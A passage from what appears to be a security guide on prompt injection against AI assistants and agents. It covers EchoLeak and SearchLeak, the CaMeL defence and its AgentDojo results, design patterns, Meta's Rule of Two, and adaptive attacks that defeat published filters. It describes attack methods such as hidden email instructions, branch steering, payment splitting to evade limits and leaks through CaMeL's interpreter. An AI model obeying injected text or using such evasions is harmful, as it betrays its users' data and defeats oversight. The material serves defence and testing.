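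Copilot could be confused in the same way. It had the manager's authority to read the Hartley contract, and it used that authority to follow instructions from a stranger who had none. Ravia makes a similar comparison to a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it.

Tymshare first changed its system so that the compiler could specify whose authority it was using. This soon became too complicated, because some applications needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not pass one. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends the same approach for AI agents.

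Capabilities are harder to apply to a language model. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging notes in separate operations, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. Copilot's model produced one answer from the manager's question, the contract and the email, and no code recorded which of them had caused it to add the image. Designs such as CaMeL are meant to restore that separation in the software around the model.

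### Other common design failures

The four mistakes below are easier to fix, because ordinary code can prevent them or limit the damage.

| Design failure | Example | Conventional fix |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval ignores the user's permissions | A trainee asks about pay and the assistant quotes the directors' salaries | Search with the trainee's own access rights, before the model sees any results |
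| The application runs the model's output as code or a database query | A manager asks for last month's sales and the model writes a command that deletes the sales table | Use fixed queries and a read-only account; run any necessary code in an isolated environment |
| The developer puts secrets in the prompt | A user persuades a chatbot to repeat the database password in its instructions | Keep the password in the code that calls the database, where the model cannot read it |
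| The model decides who is authorised | A customer claims to be an administrator and the assistant opens another customer's account | Check the login and access rights in code each time the model requests an action |

*Architecting secure Generative AI applications* recommends that an application use the user's own identity when it reads sensitive data or performs sensitive operations. Neither the trainee nor the false administrator could then get anything through the model that they could not get directly.

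Parameterised queries offer no protection if the model writes the whole database command, so the application has to limit what commands can do. A read-only account would prevent changes to the sales table, but a command could still reveal every record the account can read. The risk is greater for an assistant that runs programs on an employee's computer, where Microsoft warns that an attacker's commands might run with all of the employee's permissions.

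### How common these flaws are

*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023) reports that 31 of 36 real applications tested (86%) were susceptible to an attack method called HouYI. The attacks either used the application's model for the attacker's purposes or revealed its hidden prompt, which is one reason not to keep passwords there. The researchers selected the applications, so 86% is not an estimate for the whole market, and the models tested are now several generations old.

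Newer models are harder to fool. In June 2026, Willison reported on a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had instructions never to disclose credentials because of anything in an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded.

If those attempts had been a random sample of attacks, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.05%. But a skilled attacker does not choose attacks at random, and a single well-designed attack could succeed even after 6,000 poor ones have failed. Willison still advises against using a model where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

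In June 2026, a year after EchoLeak, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another serious flaw in Copilot that combined three bugs in its enterprise search. According to The Next Web, an attacker could have stolen emails, calendar entries and indexed files if an employee clicked one link. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so standard filters for malicious links were unlikely to flag it. EchoLeak had also relied on trust in a Microsoft address, but used that trust to get the data out.

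Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5 out of ten, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The database had also given EchoLeak 7.5, but Microsoft had given it 9.3. A buyer comparing the two flaws would therefore find them equally severe on the database's scores but 2.8 points apart on Microsoft's.

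## CaMeL: limiting what a misled model can do

CaMeL is a design for AI agents that limits what an attacker can achieve by fooling the model. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proposed it in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the actions, and ordinary code checks where each piece of data is going. The usual alternative is a filter meant to recognise hostile text, whereas CaMeL is designed on the assumption that some will get through. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he knew of no earlier defence that was claimed to give strong guarantees.

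### How CaMeL handles a request

A manager types, "Send Priya the document she asks for in her latest email." An ordinary agent would read the email and then decide what to do next, so any instruction in the email could affect that decision. CaMeL divides the work between two models. The planning model sees only the manager's request and a description of the tools. Before anything opens the email, it writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, along these lines:

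```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Priya")
title = ask_quarantined_model("Which document does this ask for?", email)
file  = find_file(title)
send_email(to="Priya", attachment=file)
```

The quarantined model reads the email and returns the document's title. It has no tools, so it cannot send or delete anything. The planning model never sees the email, the title or the file, and its program refers to them only by variable name. Willison had proposed this division in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern.

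Debenedetti and colleagues found a weakness in the pattern. If the manager had said "send it to the address in Priya's email", the quarantined model would have had to find the address too, and hidden text could make it return the attacker's. The program would then run as planned but send the document to the wrong person.

To deal with this, CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its tags. Here the title is untrusted because it came from an email, and the recipient is trusted because the manager named her. Debenedetti and colleagues call these tags capabilities, although Hardy uses that word for references that grant access to a file.

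Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a few lines of ordinary code that allow or refuse the call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) includes the policy for changing a bank password, and it allows the change only if the new password came from a trusted source such as the user. A policy for email might require that the manager named the recipient and that the recipient is allowed to read the attachment. If a call fails the check, the system can refuse it or ask the manager.

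### What an injected instruction can still change

Priya's email might quote an outsider's message containing hidden instructions to send the board minutes to the outsider's address. These instructions cannot add a second email or change the recipient, because the program is already written. The quarantined model may follow them, but it can only return a title.

That title could be "Board minutes", and the program would then fetch the minutes and attach them. The policy stops the email if Priya has no right to read them, but otherwise she gets the wrong document. If the manager had instead asked for a summary of the email containing the hidden text, that text could have made the summary false, because the policies check where data comes from and where it goes, not whether it is true.

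Hidden text can also influence which of its existing actions a program takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. Programs for these agents need many conditional steps, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. In an attack the researchers call branch steering, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website.

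CaMeL would have stopped EchoLeak only if it had a policy for displaying answers as well as one for sending emails. A quarantined model that read the Hartley contract and the attacker's email together could still have written an answer containing the attacker's image address. CaMeL's tags would have marked the answer as combining an outsider's text with a confidential price, but code would have had to check those tags before the browser loaded the image.

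### Tests on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, simulates an agent's tools and the data behind them. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four settings: 40 in an office, 21 on the chat service Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. It also has 35 attacker goals, and the tester hides instructions for them in the data that the tools return. Code then checks the final state of the simulated accounts to see whether the agent did its task and whether the attacker succeeded. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 949 attacks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran that many on each model they tested in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*.

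The revised version of the CaMeL paper reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites 84% for an undefended agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks counted as successful. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, which was enough to satisfy AgentDojo's automatic check.

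Other researchers later found a much larger loss of usefulness. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran all 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49. Of the other 48, 22 failed because the model's plan was wrong, and CaMeL's policies blocked most of the rest. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in an earlier AgentDojo set but solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw is a rival defence, and the adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

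Garby and colleagues, who also built an alternative to CaMeL, separated the effect of the policies from the effect of dividing the work between two models. They ran the 16 banking tasks three times on each of two models. CaMeL succeeded in 32 of 48 runs on one model and 34 on the other with the policies off, but in only 18 on each with them on. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, saw a similar result on the Slack tasks, where CaMeL with policies solved at most a third.

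The policies stopped few extra attacks in the banking test: 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded without them, and none of 588 succeeded with them. The difference was small partly because about two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool that a sensible plan for the user's task would never call. The policies are still worth having, because a determined attacker would choose cases where the plan already includes the tool the attack needs.

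A refusal counts as a failure in these tests, but a real product could ask the user to approve the action. The agent also should not have completed some of the lost tasks in that way. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes another system that enforces policies outside the model. The share of requests completed fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but many of the earlier completions had been unsafe, and the share that were both safe and useful rose by about 20 percentage points.

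CaMeL also makes an agent slower and more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text. In *AttriGuard* (2026), tasks took an average of 165 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds with Llama 3.3, at least ten times as long as with no defence. That delay might be acceptable for an agent that files invoices overnight, but few customers would wait nearly three minutes for a chatbot's answer.

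Stronger models lose less usefulness under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on industrial equipment tasks in which several agents work together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Much of the loss came from the planning model having to write the whole program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can change its approach after an unexpected result, but CaMeL can follow only the alternatives already written into the program.

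Better models also resist AgentDojo's attacks without CaMeL, and in the same study GPT-5.5 alone resisted all 949. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show immunity, since adaptive attacks in a large public competition have broken every leading model tested. A vendor's perfect AgentDojo score is therefore weak evidence that its defence works, unless the same model did badly without that defence.

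### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one of the more elaborate ways to contain a misled model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, including the type of design that CaMeL uses. Three of CaMeL's authors also co-wrote this paper. The six patterns share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

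| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests the developer did not foresee | Make the model pick the wrong action from the list, if the text is in the user's message |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads outside data | The freedom to change course after a surprise | Alter what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
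| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that depend on reading documents together | Falsify the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | A planning model directs a quarantined model that has no tools | The planner's judgement about what the data says | Falsify whatever the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Tasks whose steps depend on what the data says | Falsify values, unless a policy checks them |
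| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Details of the request that would have improved the answer | Influence the answer from inside retrieved data |

One of the ten case studies in the paper is a furniture shop's support chatbot, much like the kettle shop's assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat hidden instructions in its documents as a low risk because they assume the chatbot doesn't search product reviews, but the kettle shop's assistant does. The shop could drop the reviews, but it would lose a useful source of information about cracked kettles. It could instead use map-reduce, where a separate model reads each review and reports only whether it mentions a crack. Ordinary code would count the answers, so a hostile review could add one false report but could not be used to get a customer's address.

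This works because the shop knows in advance what it wants from the reviews. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they advise developers to build agents for narrower jobs.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler to apply. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

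- it processes untrusted input;
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The rule draws on the lethal trifecta but also covers changes to data, so it applies to attacks that corrupt a company's documents without stealing them.

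Meta's example is an email assistant, and each way of making it comply has a drawback. It could read only messages from trusted senders, but it would then miss a new customer's enquiry. It could work without access to the real inbox, which would be safe but useless for this job. Or it could send email only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, though checking takes up some of the time the assistant was meant to save.

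The rule applies to a whole session, whereas CaMeL tracks each value. Once the email assistant has read one stranger's message, the rule restricts everything it sends, even unrelated emails. CaMeL could let an unrelated email through because its tags would show that nothing in the email came from the stranger. But a buyer can apply the rule in an hour with a list of the agent's tools, while checking CaMeL means reading its policies and trusting its interpreter.

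Meta says the rule is meant to prevent the worst results of prompt injection but does not stop lesser ones, such as false information in an answer. It also expects the rule to be a poor fit for some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve anything.

### Policies and approvals

Someone has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date. Nikolaou and colleagues report that the four AgentDojo settings needed 28 policies, plus rules for tagging the results of 46 functions. A company that connects an agent to its real software may have far more tools, and adding a new one can make an old policy wrong.

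Policies can also miss harm that builds up over several calls. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which tests a different system for approving agents' actions, an attacker got around a payment limit by splitting the payment into small pieces. The attack worked every time until the researchers added a limit on the total. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they can't easily require, for instance, that an agent that opens an incident ticket eventually closes it. Their extension checks the whole plan against such rules before the plan runs.

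Asking users to write the policies may not help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants set their own rules for an agent and then supervised it through a simulated day. No task required the agent to use private data, but 23 of 35 participants had it ask before each use, and only 10 banned such use. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unnecessary actions that the agent carried out under these rules.

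In simulation, approvals solve much of the usefulness problem. The agents in *Approve What, Exactly?* completed all 97 AgentDojo tasks with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task. But the approvers were simulated, and real people get tired. Willison reported in August 2026 on an experiment by Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic had an incentive to show human reviewers doing badly, because it published the result to promote an automatic alternative, which it said would have blocked 89% of those commands. Even so, a buyer shouldn't treat human approval as a strong safeguard without evidence of how often people refuse dangerous requests.

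Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data. A user who says "pay the bill in this file" wants the agent to take the amount and the account number from a document that a stranger may have written. A policy strict enough to block an attacker's bill would also block legitimate ones. Garby and colleagues let their own agent's planning model mark chosen values as acceptable before it sees any outside data. With one model, this raised the number of banking tasks solved from 30 to 36 out of 48. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by replacing the contents of a file like the bill in this example. A company could reduce the risk by having a person confirm each new payee, which would interrupt people less often than approving every payment.

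### Criticism and use in products

Schulhoff originally described CaMeL as setting permissions based on the user's request, such as permission to read email but not send it. If CaMeL worked that way, it would fail whenever a task required both reading and sending. Schulhoff withdrew the description on 10 February 2026, writing in a note that it mischaracterised the original system and that the attack in the essay does not work against it. The request about Priya shows why the attack fails. The program both reads and sends email, but the text it reads cannot determine the recipient.

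More serious criticism came from Garby and colleagues, who examined the code and found ways for a program to leak secrets without the interpreter tagging them. In one, a program changes a variable only if a bank balance is low, and CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program changes it. When the balance is high, the variable stays unmarked, so the program can send an email that reveals that the balance is high. They also found that the system could treat untrusted text as trusted after it was inserted into a longer piece of text. These are faults in one implementation, and the researchers built a system with a mathematical proof that rules out leaks of this kind. A buyer who hears that a product "uses CaMeL" still needs to know who has tested its interpreter.

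Connecting several agents can create another vulnerability, even when each one runs CaMeL correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues had a coordinating agent fetch job applicants' details from a database agent, then ask a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. Hidden text in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinator pasted into its request. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so its planning model read the hidden text and added a step to email an outside address. The researchers fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately, which stopped every attack in their version of AgentDojo.

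Anthropic's rule limiting which web addresses Claude may open is a simpler check on where data comes from, and it is already in use. Ayush Paul's attack on an earlier version of that rule worked much like branch steering, because the rule allowed every link and the hostile page only influenced which ones Claude chose.

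## How well input and output filters hold up against determined attackers

A company can add an input or output filter without the application redesign that CaMeL requires. But an attacker whose message is blocked can reword it and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, four of them filters, against attackers who did this. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

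### The twelve defences

The four filters were Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks, and Model Armor is a proprietary service.

Three of the other defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so the model can distinguish it from instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds text automatically tuned against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead retrain the model on examples of attacks.

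Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker should not know. Data Sentinel prompts a separate model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the system treats the text as an attack. MELON runs the agent a second time with instructions only to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the user's request cannot be the reason, so the tools' output probably contains an injection.

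MetaSecAlign's developers reported that 2% of attacks succeeded against it on AgentDojo, a benchmark also used to test CaMeL. Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that such figures are misleading because developers usually test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or against general-purpose attack software not adapted to it.

### How the attackers worked

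The automated attacks all repeat the same loop. The software generates attacks, scores the results, keeps the most promising attacks and uses them to write new ones.

For the eight defences tested on AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attacks, eight versions at a time, based on earlier attempts and the agent's responses to them. Another model scored each attempt from 1 to 10, so the search could build on attempts that had almost worked. The search could query the target up to 800 times in each of 80 scenarios. When the target was a filter, the search also received the filter's verdict and confidence score.

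The researchers attacked the other four defences using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores. The attacking model had no safety training and received the method section of the paper describing each defence. It made 32 series of five attempts on each test case.

The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants hid an instruction in a text, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read the text, and tried again. They did not know whether a defence was in place. Shorter successful attacks scored more points, which encouraged participants to keep improving an attack after it worked.

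### What the attacks achieved

The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The standard attack is a fixed text that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Standard attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
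| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

Adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. They succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker got the model to do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

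PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half. A filter that interrupts so much work will prevent some attacks just by stopping the agent.

People did better than the automated search. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

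The experiment gave attackers more information than they would usually have. Someone who emails a hidden instruction to a Copilot user cannot see a filter's confidence score or the agent's reasoning. But anyone can download Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard or PIGuard and practise on a private copy. Keeping MELON's workings secret also helped only a little. With Llama 3.3 as the agent's model, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how MELON worked and 95% when the attacker did.

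Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because most of their attacks would certainly have failed against an agent that plans its actions before it reads the hostile text.

### Why a fixed list of old attacks makes a filter look strong

Model makers and filter developers have usually seen the attacks on such a list, or close copies, and trained against them, but a real attacker can write new ones.

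A low attack success rate can be misleading. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a vendor could put any filter in front of this model, run the same test and advertise an attack success rate of 0%. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time both without a filter and with PromptGuard.

A filter can also score well on a fixed test because its training data resembles the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors, each set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs.

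Checking the training data for copied attack strings would not have been enough to predict this. PIGuard's training data also included most of the attacks from a third benchmark, but only as short prompts. When Liu put that benchmark's attacks inside the output of an agent's tools, PIGuard caught 52% of those in its training data and 56% of the rest. A buyer should therefore ask whether the vendor's training and test data look like the text the buyer's application handles.

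Filters that look for known patterns have a similar weakness. *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a 2026 paper about a filter called prompt-shield, reports that pattern-based filters catch only about 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections. The figure comes from three outside benchmarks that prompt-shield's developers had not used to design it.

### How repeated attempts add up

The earlier figure of 63% assumes that the attempts are independent. A filter that misses 1% of attempts has a 0.99^100 chance of stopping all 100, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100.

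Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same message 100 times may be no better than sending it once, because the filter will probably give the same result each time. Some targets are also much harder than others, and an attacker can fail hundreds of times against those. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, was operating a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the actual success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%.

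Learning has the opposite effect, because attackers can use each failure to work out what to change, so later attempts may have a better chance than the first. The standard attack succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, so the formula would predict that the model could withstand any number of attempts, yet the adaptive search usually succeeded. The 63% figure is useful as a warning about large numbers of attempts, but not as a forecast for any particular filter.

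### False alarms

Suppose an application receives a million messages, 100 of which are attacks. A filter that detects 99% of attacks will catch 99 of them. If it also flags 1% of harmless messages, it will raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 102 will be a real attack. If staff spent a minute on each alarm, they would need about 168 hours to find the 99 attacks.

Raising detection to 100% would catch one more attack. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alarms, and one in 11 of the remaining alarms would be real.

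False alarms matter even more when a filter checks everything an agent reads, because one mistake can stop a whole task. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 tasks with no attacks present and counted each detector's false alarms. In one task, PIGuard gave its highest injection score to the tool output "Password updated".

The table shows six of the fifteen detectors. τ-bench is another set of agent tasks, based on customer service. The false-alarm columns use each detector's normal settings, and the detection columns use settings that allow 1% false alarms.

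| Detector | False alarms on AgentDojo | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
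| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Across all fifteen, the share of harmless tool outputs flagged ranged from none to over 90%. The results fit those of Nasr and colleagues, whose agent completed about half as many ordinary tasks with Protect AI or PIGuard as it did without a filter, but nearly as many with PromptGuard. Liu did not use adaptive attacks, so the detection figures are upper limits, including those for Horizon-Labs, which did very well.

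A detector that raised few false alarms on one set of agent tasks usually raised few on the other, but its ability to catch attacks often differed greatly between the two. False-alarm rates are also easier for a buyer to check. The kettle shop could run a week of past messages and tool outputs through a filter and read what it flagged, without hiring an attacker.

The shop should use its own data to measure how often a filter wrongly flags harmless text, because the rate depends heavily on the kind of text. In tests reported in *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a paper that presents a new jailbreak filter, PromptGuard wrongly flagged 0.6% of harmless prompts, OpenAI's moderation service 2.2%, Llama Guard 4 0.1% and the new filter 1.6%.

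*PIDS-Bench* (2026) used harder examples, including harmless messages about security. PromptGuard 2 wrongly flagged 15% of them and a small version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 18%. Two models trained specifically to detect injections wrongly flagged 38% and 47%, but they also caught many more attacks.

Suspicious words cause many of these mistakes. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that a filter called Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts that contained one word typical of attacks, and 10.6% of those that contained three. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) mixed real attacks with harmless prompts that used similar language. With false alarms limited to 1%, a filter called LLM Guard caught none of the attacks. A filter that reacts to such wording could wrongly flag a customer who writes "ignore my previous message, the kettle has arrived".

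Most of the detectors in these comparisons are free to download, but Model Armor and OpenAI's moderation service are not. A company considering another closed product may have only the vendor's figures until it runs a trial.

### What filters can still do

Filters can stop attackers who reuse an old prompt with little change. In the Gemini tests, PIGuard and MELON cut the standard attack's success rate from 30% to zero, and Protect AI halved it. PromptGuard and Model Armor barely helped. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have some value against unsophisticated attacks if the application has other defences.

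There is also evidence that filters increase the number of queries an attack needs. The search needed a median of 13 queries to break Gemini with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they understate the extra work, but 46 automated queries are still not much of an obstacle.

MELON made a larger difference to human attackers. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of contestants' submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. In the PromptGuard challenge, a higher share of submissions succeeded with the filter than without it for five of the six models. The filter probably did not help the attackers, who may have become more skilled or reused attacks that had worked elsewhere, but the contest provides no sign that it hindered them.

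The argument that filters are useful for their logs rests more on reasoning than on measurement, because none of these experiments tested whether staff reading the alarms would have caught an attacker. Repeated alarms from one account can expose a persistent attacker, but an attacker who practises on a private copy may send the shop only one message, which the filter may not flag.

Filters are more promising when they enforce a narrow rule. Schulhoff, who co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second* and is otherwise dismissive of guardrails, concedes that one might be useful for stopping a chatbot from discussing competitors. Schulhoff also thinks it is easier to keep a model off a forbidden subject than to defend an agent. An email assistant, for example, has to send some emails and refuse others that may look similar.

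Anthropic's filters for cyberattacks and biology are examples of narrow rules. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), they blocked about 55% fewer requests on Claude Fable 5.2 than on the previous version. Anthropic says the new safeguards are equally robust. Blocking less without losing robustness would be an improvement if the company has tested that claim well, but the number of blocks does not show how many were mistakes.

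More precise rules can help reduce filters' mistakes. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's filters for that model triggered 85% less often than those for Fable, partly because they allowed users to analyse source code. They still blocked attempts to find flaws in compiled programs.

### How far the models themselves have improved

Most of the models Nasr and colleagues attacked are now more than a year old. Newer models resist prompt injection much better, even without a separate filter. Willison (2026) also thinks training by AI laboratories has made such attacks much harder, though not impossible.

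Attack success rates have fallen quickly in Anthropic's tests of browser agents. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, from May 2026, according to VentureBeat. The rate for Opus 5, released in July, was 3.7%, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

The same tests provide some of the best evidence for filters. With Anthropic's safeguards on, the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.5%. For Opus 5, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, although that is too few to rule out a true rate of 2%. Opus 5's safeguards check what the model reads for injections, and a separate classifier reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out. Anthropic built them for its own models, so they may work better than a general filter from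 another company. Safeguards were also much less effective in the 200-attempt test of Opus 4.6, where they reduced the success rate only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

The Decoder reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published the comparison. The benchmark uses 1,130 existing attacks in 28 scenarios, so new attacks written for Opus 5 might succeed more often.

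OpenAI has tried to address this problem by training an attacking model, GPT-Red, and using its attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI says its recent models had already scored about as high as they could on common robustness tests, yet its earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

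The 0.05% figure calls for some caution because OpenAI had trained the model against the same attacker. Nasr and colleagues expect training to give real protection when the attacks adapt during training, but only against the kinds of attack it includes. The 3.77% figure is also more relevant to a shop whose assistant reads reviews and emails.

Later releases have continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, also released in September, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

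Cheaper models are catching up too, which matters to a shop that wants to keep down the cost of each conversation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's most capable models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mainly when it had to operate a computer through its screen. The shop's assistant doesn't need to do that, because it calls a few fixed tools.

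## A competent security test of one application, step by step

A test of the whole application can show a company what a successful attacker could do with the company's tools and data. Better models and filters lower the chance that an attack succeeds, but they don't show this. The example in this section, including its test results, is invented. An outdoor-clothing retailer has an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds of up to $200. Requests for larger refunds go to an employee, who sees the email and the assistant's summary of it on an internal web page, the staff dashboard. The retailer hires two testers for two weeks. Their method comes from published guides and from practitioners' accounts of real tests.

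### Agreeing the scope and the harms

The retailer and the testers first decide which parts of the application to test and how long to spend. *LLMs in Applications* (2025), by the testing firm Include Security, bases this decision mainly on what the model can access. A chatbot that only quotes public help pages needs little time, but the refund assistant needs much more because it can read orders and move money.

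They then list the harms that matter. A customer might see someone else's records, the retailer might pay a refund it shouldn't, or an outsider might gain an employee's access. A rude reply would be embarrassing, but they agree to spend little time testing for one.

This discussion shows that the rules don't specify whether the $200 limit applies to each refund or to each order. If it applies to each refund, a customer could recover $900 in five payments. The retailer says it meant $200 per order, and the testers write that down. Without a written rule, they could not say whether two refunds of $150 on one order are a flaw.

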